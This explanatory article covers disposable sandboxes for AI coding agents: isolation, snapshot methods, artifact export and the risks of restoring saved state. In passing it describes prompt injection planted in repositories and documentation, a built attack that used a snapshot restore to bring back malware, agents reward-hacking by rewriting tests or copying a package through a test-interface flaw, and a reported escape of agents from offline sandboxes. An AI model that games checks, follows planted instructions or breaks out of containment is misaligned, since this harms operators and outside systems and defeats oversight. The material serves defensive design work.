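# Disposable workspaces for AI agents: snapshots, artifact export and destroying the sandbox after each job

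## What is a disposable workspace, and what is it meant to prevent?

A disposable workspace is a computing environment that exists for a single job. AI agents that write software often work in one. A program called the control plane starts a machine from a prepared state, the agent does its work there, a few chosen files are exported, and the control plane destroys everything else. The code that an agent writes and runs may be faulty or hostile, and destroying the machine also removes any damage the code did to it.

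### Agents and the machines they run on

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. Software around the model runs each command on a real machine and returns the output as text. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe this cycle as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. They add that production systems cap steps, cost and running time because a loop without limits can run indefinitely.

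Most of the risk comes from letting the agent act. An agent that repairs a program has to run it to find out whether the repair worked, so it needs permission to execute code that nobody has read. NVIDIA's red team explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, and that a filter that inspects their commands can't monitor what happens once a command has started another program. Operators therefore confine the whole environment instead of relying on judging each command.

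The sandbox is the isolated machine or container in which the agent's commands run. The workspace consists of the files, installed packages and running processes in the sandbox that a job can change. Sandboxes are commonly built as containers or microVMs. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. The choice matters for hostile code because a shared kernel is exposed to anything that runs in the container, and NVIDIA warns that a flaw in that kernel can give an attacker control of the entire host. With a microVM, the attacker also has to break through the virtualization layer.

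Virtual machines used to be too slow and heavy to throw away after every small task. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues describe the microVM software that Amazon built so that it no longer had to choose between strong isolation and low overhead. Each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory and starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 per second. At those speeds, most of the time needed to give each job a fresh machine is spent setting up the software inside it.

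That setup begins with a base image, the prepared and trusted state from which new workspaces start. OpenAI's cloud coding agent, Codex, has a default image called "universal" that includes common programming languages, packages and tools. A snapshot is a saved copy of a workspace's state that an operator can restore later. Operators can take one at any time, even after an agent has run, so a snapshot is only as trustworthy as everything that ran in the workspace before it.

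### One job from start to finish

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code and its history. A function that adds one month to a date gives the wrong answer for 31 January, so it fails a test, which is a short program that checks other code.

1. The control plane starts a sandbox from the base image and copies the repository into it.
2. The agent runs the test, reads the error message and finds that a date library is missing. It installs the library from a package registry, a server that stores software packages for many users.
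3. The agent edits the function and runs the test again. The first attempt breaks a different test. The second attempt passes them all.
4. The control plane exports a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, along with a report of the test results. A person reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.
5. The control plane destroys the machine.

Only the patch, the test report and any log the control plane kept should remain after the job. Destroying the sandbox removes the installed library, temporary files, any settings the agent changed and any background processes it left running. The patch and the report are called artifacts, which are records meant to leave the sandbox. The export path is the route they take out, including the checks applied on the way. The registry is a shared service, a system that several sandboxes can reach.

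Commercial products follow this outline closely. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Cloud environments*, the service creates a container, checks out the repository at a chosen version and runs the customer's setup script. The agent then runs commands in a loop and, when it finishes, shows its answer and the changed lines. The setup script has internet access and can use secrets, such as passwords and access keys. As precautions, Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts and leaves the agent's internet access off unless the customer turns it on. A customer who keeps the default must therefore install the date library during setup.

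GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a similar product with an "ephemeral development environment" and tight limits on what the agent can change outside it. The agent can change only the repository named in the task, works on one branch (a parallel line of changes) at a time, and can open only one pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers may accept or refuse. A session lasts at most 59 minutes.

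In these products, a fresh workspace may start from a cached state rather than the base image. OpenAI caches a container's state for up to 12 hours after the setup script has run, so that new tasks start faster. For business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache. They therefore have to trust the cached state too, because if the setup script fetches a bad package, their colleagues' jobs can receive it for hours afterward.

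### Persistence, contamination and the directions of spread

Persistence means that a change made by one job survives after the job ends. Contamination means that one job's leftovers affect another job, a test result or outside systems. Some persistence is wanted, such as when a job produces a patch. In a disposable workspace, a change persists only if a person or a rule selects it, whereas on an ordinary computer changes persist by default.

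Leftovers from one job can affect later jobs. If the machine from the example stayed in use, the date library would still be on it the next day. Another agent's tests might then pass there and fail everywhere else, because nobody recorded that the code needs the library. An attacker could also use leftovers deliberately, by leaving an altered copy of a common tool for the next job to run. Destroying the machine prevents both problems, provided the next job starts from a state that the first one could not write to.

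Contamination can also spread between jobs that are running at the same time. Two sandboxes may share a host, a kernel, a package registry or a build cache (a store of intermediate results that speeds up later builds). Preventing this kind of spread requires separating the sandboxes while they run, because deleting them afterwards is too late. Zhou and colleagues write that Codex-style agents usually run each task in its own sandbox, with its own file-system snapshot, network restrictions and resource quotas, so that one execution cannot contaminate another.

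A job can also affect systems outside the sandbox, and destroying the sandbox does not reverse those effects. A patch that someone accepts becomes part of a product, a network request reaches a server that the control plane does not own, and a stolen password keeps working until its owner changes it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious known case, from July 2026, in which agents in sandboxes meant to have no internet access got out through a shared package service and broke into another company's systems.

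### Where bad code comes from

The most common source of damage is probably accidental error. An agent deletes the wrong folder, fills the disk with log files, or changes a system setting to get past an error message and never changes it back. On a developer's laptop, each of these mistakes takes somebody an afternoon to fix. With a disposable workspace, the operator discards the machine and runs the job again.

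Other people's text and code are a more dangerous source. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads while working and follows as if it were an instruction. NVIDIA calls it the primary threat to coding agents and says attackers can plant it in repositories, pull requests, a project's recorded history, and the instruction files that agents read when they start work. In the example job, a sentence hidden in the date library's documentation might tell the agent to send the project's access keys to some address. A malicious package can do harm without a prompt injection, because its code runs when the agent installs or uses it. Attackers can also combine the two. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of assessments, reports that misdirection through legitimate steps such as package installation routinely defeats defenses that consist of instructions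 to the model.

Finally, the model may be pursuing something other than the task. Developers train coding agents by rewarding them for results that a program can check. OpenAI said it trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. But an agent can pass a test without writing working code. In the example, it could rewrite the test, or make the function return the expected answer only for 31 January. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI reports that most instances are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history, and that they have become more complex as models have become more capable. One agent told to recreate a software package found a previously unknown weakness in its testing interface, used the weakness to copy the original, and submitted the copy.

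An operator who looks at a used machine often cannot tell which of these has occurred, or whether any has. Deleting the machine removes a forgotten process or a planted tool without the operator having to find it. The procedure is the same on the large majority of machines, where nothing went wrong.

### A practice older than agents

Software companies reached the same conclusion about build machines well before language models could use them. A build service runs source code from many people and turns it into finished programs, so it too executes code that its owner has not read. GitHub runs these jobs on hosted "runners". Each runner is a new virtual machine, except for the smallest single-processor type, which is a container on a shared machine. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, a security researcher's article from December 2023, quotes GitHub as saying that a hosted runner,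 unlike a machine the customer supplies, is "always a clean isolated virtual machine". GitHub destroys it when the job ends. GitHub recommends that customers use their own machines only with private repositories, because a stranger could propose a change to a public project and have its code run on a machine that stays in service afterward.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a general form of the disposable workspace. Its control SI-14, "Non-persistence", calls for components and services that are "initiated in a known state and terminated" at the end of a session or at regular intervals. Each organization chooses the components and the frequency. NIST's most recent revision of the catalog, in August 2025, did not change SI-14.

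NIST justifies the control on the grounds that attackers have less time to find and exploit a weakness in a component that is removed often. Its concern is advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers, and it advises organizations to assume that some of their attacks will succeed over a long enough period. NIST also argues, as noted above, that periodic refreshing doesn't require anyone to establish first whether a compromise has occurred, which is often difficult. However, refreshing too often can make a system unstable.

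SI-14 has three enhancements, which are optional additions that strengthen the basic control, and each has a counterpart in an agent's sandbox. Enhancement 1 requires that refreshed software and data come from trusted sources, such as read-only media or secure offline storage. For an agent, that source is the base image, which implies that no job should be able to modify it. Enhancement 2 says organizations should refresh information or generate it on demand, and delete it once they no longer need it. Codex's removal of secrets before the agent starts is an example. Enhancement 3 says connections should open on demand and close after a request is complete or after a period of disuse, because a standing connection gives an intruder a path to other systems. An operator who destroys every machine on time but keeps a connection open from each one to a shared registry can satisfy the basic control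 without meeting enhancement 3.

Software builds have a more exact standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of guidelines that an industry group maintains, now in version 1.2. It grew out of attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior during each build. SLSA's *Build* track has levels from 0 to 3. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the software was produced. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to produce and sign that record. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, where builds cannot influence one another even within the same project.

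The detailed text of Level 3 contains five guarantees under the heading "Isolated". They carry over to agents with little change.

| What SLSA Build Level 3 requires | What it would mean in the example job |
|---|---|
| A build cannot access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | The agent cannot sign a false record of how it made the patch |
| Builds that overlap in time cannot influence one another | An agent on the same host cannot alter the memory of the running test |
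| A build cannot persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build | The next job finds neither the date library nor the agent's edits |
| A build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses | A tampered library in the cache cannot replace the real one in a colleague's job |
| The platform opens no service that allows remote influence, unless provenance records every such interaction | Nobody can steer the job from outside without leaving a trace |

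The wording of these guarantees has been stable. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* lists the same five in version 1.0, and the first draft made the ephemeral environment a separate requirement. Only the third guarantee calls for disposal. The others concern what a build can reach while it runs, so a platform could destroy every machine promptly and still fail the other four guarantees required for Level 3.

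SLSA Level 3 ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely," but it doesn't prevent a producer from running a risky or insecure one. Builds may access the network and call on machines outside the platform's protection. This limit is sensible when a company is building its own product and wants to keep strangers from interfering. With an agent, the intentions behind the build are also in doubt. Isolation still protects other builds on the platform, because SLSA treats whoever defines the build steps as untrusted, but it offers no assurance about the agent's patch.

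### Harm during the job

Destroying the workspace does not stop harm done while the job is running. If the agent in the example follows a planted instruction and sends out an access key in its second minute, deleting the machine an hour later does not undo the leak. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the dangers of a connected agent as prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, downloading malware or vulnerable code, and using material under restrictive licenses. It recommends allowing only the necessary sites and types of request, and reviewing the agent's output and work log. These measures apply either before the machine is deleted or to what has already left it.

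NVIDIA's guidance makes controls on outgoing network traffic, on writing files outside the workspace and on changing configuration files mandatory, but only recommends limiting a sandbox's lifetime. NIST's argument about time is also somewhat weaker for agents, because it applies best to an intruder who must first find the machine and then study it. An agent that has gone wrong is already inside when the session starts and works at the speed of a program, so a 59-minute session gives it plenty of time to do damage.

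Disposal also depends on the sandbox having contained the code. Deleting the workspace does not remove code that has escaped to the host or reached the control plane, and the next workspace may then start from an image that the intruder controls. SLSA Level 3 explicitly does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself, and it leaves users to decide which platforms to trust.

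## What does a workspace snapshot capture, and how is it taken and restored?

Each new workspace starts from saved state, and snapshot methods differ in how much of a workspace they save. In the example job, a method that saves only the project folder would restore the edited date function but lose the date library if the agent had installed it elsewhere. A method that saves the whole disk would restore the library too, but not a test server the agent had left running.

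### Levels of saved state

Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, saves the files a developer tells it to track. It misses installed packages, running processes and any file the developer left out. Some coding agents close part of this gap with a "shadow" Git repository, a second history kept separate from the project's own. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems that save and restore state. One of them, the coding agent Cline, saves every file in the workspace folder, tracked or not, after each file change or terminal command. Another, Hermes, saves just before it changes a file. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. Shadow repositories generally leave out system software, process memory and files outside the chosen folder.

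Agent frameworks such as LangGraph save the conversation, intermediate results and the steps still to run. This lets an interrupted agent resume, but it doesn't restore anything in the workspace.

The remaining methods work at the level of the operating system or the virtual machine. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual methods and gives the times below, most of which grow with the amount of data. The process checkpoint figures are averages from the paper's own tests.

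| Method | Captures | Misses | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | Tracked files | Other files, processes | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copy of a folder | All files in the folder | Files elsewhere, processes | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Container layer | Files changed in the container | Processes | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot | Everything on the disk | Processes | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
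| Process checkpoint | Memory, connections, references to open files | The contents of the files | 0.35 s | 0.10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | The machine's memory and virtual hardware | Disk files, unless the operator copies them | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |

A machine restored from a disk snapshot has to start up again. *Filesystem only snapshots*, from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, illustrates this with a short program that writes a file, starts a background process, then pauses and resumes the sandbox. Afterward, the file is still there, but the process is gone. An agent that only needs its files can restart whatever was running, but it loses anything that existed only in memory, such as a half-finished debugging session.

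### Copy-on-write, step by step

With copy-on-write, many workspaces share one copy of the disk's data, and the system duplicates a piece only when a program writes to it. Copying a disk of several gigabytes for each job would be slow, and it would be wasteful because a job changes very little of the disk.

Containers on Linux often use the overlay file system for this. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes how it places a writable "upper" layer over one or more "lower" layers and presents them to programs as a single tree of folders. In the example job it would work like this:

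1. The control plane uses the base image and the repository as lower layers and puts an empty upper layer on top.
2. The agent runs the test. The programs involved read their files straight from the lower layers, and the kernel copies nothing.
3. The agent installs the date library. Its files are new, so they go into the upper layer.
4. The agent opens the source file with the faulty function in order to edit it. The kernel first copies the whole file into the upper layer, and the edit changes that copy. The original stays where it was, hidden behind the new file of the same name.
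5. The agent deletes a sample file that came with the base image. The kernel can't remove it from the lower layer, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the name.
6. The job ends and the control plane deletes the upper layer. The base image is exactly as it was.

Copy-on-write thus gives the base image the protection that NIST's catalog implies it needs, but only against writes that go through the overlay.

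The same layers can serve as snapshots. To save the current state, the operator makes the upper layer read-only and puts a new empty layer above it. To restore that state, the operator discards everything above the saved layer. However, Dong and colleagues point out that standard Linux fixes the stack of layers when it mounts the file system. Changing the stack requires unmounting the file system, which is impossible while the agent has a file open.

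Step 4 can also use a lot of disk space because the overlay file system copies entire files. Changing one line of a 500 MB data file uses another 500 MB. Disk snapshots avoid this by working on the small numbered blocks beneath the file system, so only the blocks that change need new space.

### One base image under many workspaces

A calculation for the example job shows how much sharing saves. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the sandbox platform where the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, reports a size of 6.0 GB for the sampled Python images. Suppose 1,000 jobs like the date repair start from an image of that size. Each needs a 50 MB repository and writes 10 MB of its own, mostly the date library and temporary files from the tests. The edited source file adds only a few kilobytes.

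| Arrangement | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Each job has a full copy of everything | 1,000 × 6.06 GB | 6,060 GB |
| Jobs share the base image | 6 GB + 1,000 × 60 MB | 66 GB |
| Jobs share the base image and the repository | 6.05 GB + 1,000 × 10 MB | about 16 GB |
| The same, plus a full 2 GB memory snapshot of each job | 16 GB + 1,000 × 2 GB | about 2,016 GB |

Memory snapshots cancel most of the storage savings unless they also record only changes. If every job started from the same 2 GB memory snapshot and then changed 200 MB of it, the total would fall to about 218 GB.

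DeepSeek's own figures show the same pattern. In one week in early 2026, DSec's microVMs ran 53,590 task-specific workspaces on two shared base images. Together with 4,889 snapshots, these took up 50.9 TB, or less than 1 GB per workspace. DSec's containers shared less, using 11,266 base images for 102,171 workspaces.

Most jobs read only a small part of their image. In the DSec sample, containers read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data, depending on the programming language, so the platform fetches data only when a program first reads it. Huang and colleagues tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines. All tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than 60 when the machines downloaded complete images first, and each machine wrote about 700 GB to disk instead of more than 1,600 GB.

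### Saving processes

If a job has processes running, its files are only part of its state. The usual Linux tool for saving processes is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). It stops a process and all its child processes, writes their memory to disk along with a record of their network connections and open files, and can later rebuild them. CRIU does not save the contents of the open files. It reopens them by name on restore, so the right versions have to be in place first.

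CRIU can also save incrementally. The kernel marks each page of memory (a block of usually 4 KB) that a process has written to since the last save, and the next save includes only those pages. Restoring the latest state therefore requires every earlier save it builds on, and Dong and colleagues found that restores slow down as this chain of saves grows.

### Pausing, saving and resuming a microVM

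A virtual machine snapshot includes all the processes at once, and the guest's kernel with them. Firecracker's documentation sets out the procedure.

1. *Pause.* The control plane sends a command that stops the microVM's virtual processors. crosvm's *Architecture*, the documentation of a similar program, explains why the order matters there. crosvm freezes the processors before the virtual devices, because a running processor could start new device activity in the middle of the save.
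2. *Save.* Firecracker writes one file with the contents of memory and another with the state of the processors and devices. A full snapshot contains all of the memory. A "diff" snapshot contains only the pages that changed since the previous save, and Firecracker cannot resume it until the operator has merged it into a full one.
3. *Copy the disks.* Firecracker leaves the disk files to the operator, who should copy them before the microVM runs again. Otherwise the disk will be ahead of the memory.
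4. *Continue or stop.* The original microVM can resume as if nothing had happened, or the operator can end it.
5. *Load.* A new Firecracker process opens the saved files. It needs access to the same disks and network devices at the same relative paths.
6. *Resume.* The loaded microVM is still paused. After the resume command, its programs continue from the point where they stopped.

Loading is fast because Firecracker doesn't read the whole memory file at the start. It fetches each page when the guest first uses it and puts anything the guest writes into a private copy (copy-on-write), so many microVMs can run from one memory file. That file has to stay in place and unchanged while any of them is running, and altering it corrupts their memory.

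A restored machine's clock continues from the moment of the snapshot until somebody corrects it, and its network connections may be dead. If an operator restores one snapshot many times, the copies share any secrets and random numbers that were in memory. Firecracker treats snapshot files as trusted. It runs a basic check for accidental damage on the state file only, and leaves operators to authenticate and encrypt the files.

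The disk accounts for little of the time such a snapshot takes. Dong and colleagues measured two sandbox products built on virtual machines, E2B and Tencent's CubeSandbox, and found that handling files took at most 11% of the time in any save or restore. CubeSandbox spent 84% of each save on the memory snapshot. E2B spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent's software inside the machine to respond again.

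### Files and processes out of step

Many agent systems save files but not processes, or handle the two separately. Dong and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because a process's memory depends on the files it has read.

Suppose the agent in the example job has loaded its first, faulty edit of the date function into an open Python session. If the control plane then restores only the files to their state before the edit, the session still has the faulty version in memory. A test that passed before the edit now fails, and the files on disk don't show why. If the control plane instead restores only the session, the session's memory predates the edit, but the file on disk still contains the edit.

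According to the paper, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the project with Git, which loses the process state or leaves it out of sync with the files. One remedy is to restore the files, restart the agent's process and rerun all its earlier commands. In the paper's tests, this took 14.2 seconds per restore, and copying files accounted for only 4% of that time.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how the agent works. An agent that runs each command in a new process carries almost nothing over in memory, so restoring its files may be enough. Dong and colleagues base their argument on how operating systems work. Their experiments measure speed and do not measure how often a mismatch leads an agent to a wrong result.

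Restoring a snapshot can also leave the conversation inconsistent with the files. Cline lets users restore either the files or the conversation alone. If they restore only the files, the conversation the model reads still describes edits that no longer exist.

### Copying the workspace before each risky command

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, uses the simplest method, saving only files. The design borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a change either completes or leaves no trace. A filter lets the agent's read-only commands run directly and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, such as one that installs a package, the prototype copies the entire workspace folder. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error code and deletes the copy if the command succeeds.

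Yan tested the prototype on a Python project of about 250 MB, using a very small language model with 26 million parameters. In 80 attempts, 20 in each of four categories, the prototype ran all the harmless commands, blocked all the destructive ones, reversed all the failures and kept all the valid changes. Installing a package took an average of 6.51 seconds in the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. The paper gives this overhead as 14.5%, but it is about 39% based on those times.

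Copying also takes more time and disk space as the workspace grows. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds was spent duplicating 250 MB. At the same speed, a 6 GB workspace would add about 44 seconds to each command in the third group and temporarily need another 6 GB of disk. The file system on Yan's test machine supported copy-on-write snapshots, but the prototype did not use them, to stay portable.

The more serious weakness is the rule for deciding when to roll back. It relies on error codes, which show whether a command failed, not whether it did harm. In the example job, the agent's first edit runs without an error, so the prototype keeps it and deletes the copy. The next test run fails because of that edit, but rolling back then removes only what the test run wrote. The prototype would also keep the result of a command that deleted the wrong folder and reported success, unless the filter recognized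 the command. Yan's tests did not cover this kind of damage, and they timed an installation rather than a rollback.

### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

DeltaBox saves files and processes together, fast enough to use after almost every action. Its design is based on recorded agent sessions, in which one step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so saving everything each time is mostly wasted work.

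To save and restore files, DeltaBox modifies the overlay file system so that layers can be switched while files are open. Saving freezes the current writable layer and adds an empty one, and restoring switches back to an earlier stack of layers. For small edits to large files, DeltaBox uses a feature of the underlying file system that copies only the changed 4 KB blocks.

DeltaBox snapshots processes with "fork", the standard Linux operation for duplicating a running process. The duplicate shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it, so making it takes little time or memory. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template and forks it again whenever the agent needs to return to that point. In the background, CRIU writes the same state to disk as a fallback, in case DeltaBox has to drop the template to free memory.

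DeltaBox snapshots the files and the memory after one action finishes and before the next begins, so both reflect the same moment. The agent is already waiting for the language model's next output at that point. Each save takes 10.83 ms of work and did not delay the agent in the tests.

The test workload was tree search, in which an agent tries several ways of continuing a task and returns to an earlier point when one fails. The researchers recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and replayed them on six systems. A search had about 26 saves and 28 restores.

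| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| File copy, then repeating all commands | 313 ms (one copy per search) | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker diff snapshots with a copy-on-write disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

If DeltaBox has dropped the template, a restore takes 9.29 ms. In complete replays of 12 searches, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time that the model and the commands took, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox added 74–104%.

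This speed requires more memory because templates accumulate as a search goes deeper. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates, delete those that the search can no longer reach, and skip saving after commands that only read files. Such commands made up 77% of the save points in a typical search.

DeltaBox's advantage over E2B and CubeSandbox comes partly from restoring less. Those products restore a complete virtual machine, and each branch of a search usually has its own. DeltaBox keeps all the branches of a task inside one microVM, where they share a kernel, and it does not save files outside the project repository. A rollback therefore would not undo a change to the kernel or remove a library the agent had installed outside the repository. This is a reasonable trade for undoing mistakes, but for hostile code the operator still has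 to destroy the microVM. The researchers did not try to attack one branch from another. They also replayed recorded sessions, so they did not test whether agents solve more problems when rollback is fast.

### Planarian: containers that agents can roll back

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent itself a command for returning to an earlier state. Inside the sandbox, it combines CRIU with ZFS, a copy-on-write file system that can take a snapshot without copying file data. It also tries to reverse changes on remote services, though the prototype does this only for SQL databases.

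To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for running commands to finish and holds back new ones. It then freezes every process in the container, takes the CRIU checkpoint and the ZFS snapshot, records its position in the log of remote requests, and unfreezes the processes. The snapshot is valid only if every part succeeds. To restore a snapshot, Planarian stops the container, reverses the remote changes, restores the files, and finally rebuilds the processes. The agent keeps its conversation, and Planarian adds a note describing the restored state and what happened the last time work continued from there. This handles the mismatch between files and conversation while keeping what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

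The main technical problem was that CRIU cannot save incrementally right after a restore. The kernel marks all the memory of a rebuilt process as newly written, so the next save is a full one, which is slow for an agent that rolls back often. Planarian clears these marks just before the restored processes start running. It also adjusts the time recorded on the earlier checkpoint so that CRIU accepts it as a basis for the next one. With 8 GB of memory in use, the first save after a rollback was 11 times faster than with CRIU's own incremental mode.

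Guo and colleagues measured Planarian's total overhead by replaying recorded sessions and saving a snapshot after each of the agent's commands. Planarian runs on the container software Podman, and they mainly compared it with Podman's own snapshot function, which exports everything at each save.

| Workload | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
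| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | under 3% | 59% |

With 8 GB of data, Planarian saved memory 74 times faster than the full export and files 231 times faster. Restoring was 4 times faster for memory and 67 times for files. However, exporting everything is a weak baseline, and the experiments did not include E2B or DeltaBox. Much of the low overhead also depends on saving during the wait for the language model, and faster responses would shorten that wait.

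Unlike the DeltaBox study, this one tested live whether rollback improves an agent's performance. In the video game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that could not. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Agents that could not go back but whose games the system still saved also scored higher than agents without snapshots, so rollback probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers had included this group because saving can disturb a game's timing. Three games are also a narrow basis for conclusions about software work. As with DeltaBox, nobody tested the system with an agent trying to defeat it.

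### Before, during and after the job

The same mechanisms give different assurances depending on when the operator takes the snapshot.

A snapshot taken before the job provides a clean start. Of the three moments, this is the only one that can yield a state no agent has touched. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes a service that starts the customer's application while building an image, takes a Firecracker snapshot when the build is complete, and restores each new microVM from it, so the application is already running when a job begins. The state that Codex caches after its setup script also falls into this category, because the agent has not yet started.

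DeepSeek has agents prepare many of the environments in which other agents will later train. The building agent installs what a task needs and saves the result as an incremental disk snapshot, from which new sandboxes start. As precautions, Huang and colleagues list separate accounts for building and running, removal of leftover data so that reference answers don't end up in the image, and quality checks. Even though the image is new to the agent that receives it, it needs the same review as any other artifact because an earlier agent made it.

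During the job, snapshots let the agent's mistakes be undone. They can also remove the temporary files that tests create. DeltaBox can save a snapshot before a test run, collect the result and then restore the snapshot. Somebody has to notice a mistake while a snapshot from before it still exists. Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project, so it may have discarded the right one by the time a person reads the patch. The snapshot may also contain a hostile change that nobody has found.

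A snapshot taken at the end of a job can serve as a record for investigators or a point to resume from. DeepSeek's DSec resumes interrupted work this way. When a training run loses its processors to another project, DSec saves each microVM's memory and execution state, ends the Firecracker process to free the memory, and restores the machine when the next request arrives. Wu and colleagues report that E2B keeps snapshots until the customer deletes them. If a snapshot is kept, destroying the sandbox stops the processes, but the whole workspace remains in storage and anyone with access to the snapshot can start it again.

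## When does restoring a snapshot bring trouble back?

Restoring a snapshot brings back everything in it, including changes nobody noticed when saving it. A restore can also cause new problems, because systems outside the sandbox keep their current state and several machines may start from the same saved memory.

### Changes left by untrusted code

Suppose the date library in the example job is malicious and alters the program that runs the tests so that every test appears to pass. If the control plane saves that workspace before destroying the machine and starts the next 50 jobs from the snapshot, all 50 have the altered program and their test reports are worthless. Each job still gets a new machine, so the problem is easy to overlook.

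A hostile process that is running when a memory snapshot is taken would continue after the restore. AWS says its Firecracker snapshots include background services, scheduled tasks and child processes.

Some products save used workspaces automatically. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, makes sandboxes persistent by default. It takes a snapshot whenever a session stops and resumes the next session from the latest snapshot. TanStack, an open-source project, offers a toolkit for running coding agents in sandboxes. According to its *Portable Sandbox Snapshots*, the toolkit saves the workspace files and the conversation after a successful run and restores them into a new sandbox later. People need something like this to continue earlier work, but it also carries problems from a bad session into later ones.

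TanStack restricts what a snapshot can bring back. According to *What a Snapshot Stores*, saving stops with an error if the toolkit finds an executable file or a symbolic link (a file that points to another). The default rules also leave out Git's own folder, installed JavaScript packages, and the agent instruction files CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The documented exclusions do not include AGENTS.md, where the toolkit writes the agent's standing instructions during setup. Since the toolkit restores saved files after setup, a hostile line that one job added to AGENTS.md could apparently reach the next job. Hostile code can also return in ordinary source files, because a Python script can run without being marked as executable.

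Wu and colleagues built an attack on the Hermes agent in which a restore brought back malware that the agent had already removed. Hermes saved the project just before deleting the malicious code. The cleaned project passed a security scan, but a later step failed and the user restored the saved files. The malware returned, but Hermes still had the record of the passed scan, so it released the project without scanning again. The attacker had supplied some of the agent's instructions and arranged the failure, but had not touched the snapshot or the scanner. One precaution is to tie each scan result to the exact version of the files scanned, so that a restore makes the result invalid.

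More generally, operators should never promote a used workspace to a base image, but build base images from a written list of the repository, the setup commands and the packages with their exact versions. If every job needs the date library, the operator adds it to the list and rebuilds the image, instead of saving the machine on which an agent installed it. TanStack's *Lifecycle & Snapshots* describes a snapshot of this kind, which the toolkit takes after setup to avoid repeating the installation. A listed package can still be malicious, but the operator can find it on the list, remove it and rebuild, whereas a workspace that an agent has used has no such list.

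When people need to resume used workspaces, operators can at least keep them separate. Helix's *Snapshotter Module*, part of another agent toolkit, by default blocks a session from restoring another session's snapshot, because sessions that share storage could otherwise mix their data.

### Secrets in saved state

If a snapshot contains an access key, every workspace restored from it does too. In the example job, the setup step might use a key to download a private repository. The key could remain in a settings file, Git's configuration or the memory of a running process. If the snapshot were then restored for a thousand agents, they would all have a key that only the setup step needed.

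Saving memory also makes secrets last longer, because a key that would have vanished when the program ended is now stored in a file. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about starting cloud programs from saved memory, identifies the handling of cryptographic secrets as one of the main difficulties. One solution is to wipe such secrets from memory before taking the snapshot.

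Operators can use exclusion rules to keep files containing secrets out of snapshots. TanStack's defaults skip any file or folder whose name starts with ".env", a common place for passwords and keys. The toolkit also replaces known secret values with zero bytes before storing a file. A custom exclusion rule replaces the default rules unless the developer copies them first, so someone who only wants to skip a build folder could accidentally start saving the ".env" files.

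TanStack's *Pick Which Files to Keep* warns that file rules apply only to workspace files and empty folders, and that the snapshot still includes the full conversation and every generated artifact. If the agent printed a password file while debugging, the password may remain in the saved conversation. File rules don't help with a memory snapshot either, because they select files by name and the same secret may be in a process's memory.

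It is safer to supply credentials only after the restore. TanStack's *Provisioning (Advanced)* describes how a developer lists the required secrets by name and the toolkit fills in their values whenever it creates, resumes or restores a sandbox. The saved configuration contains only the names. An operator using memory snapshots must take the snapshot before supplying any credentials, because a process that has received a key holds it in memory.

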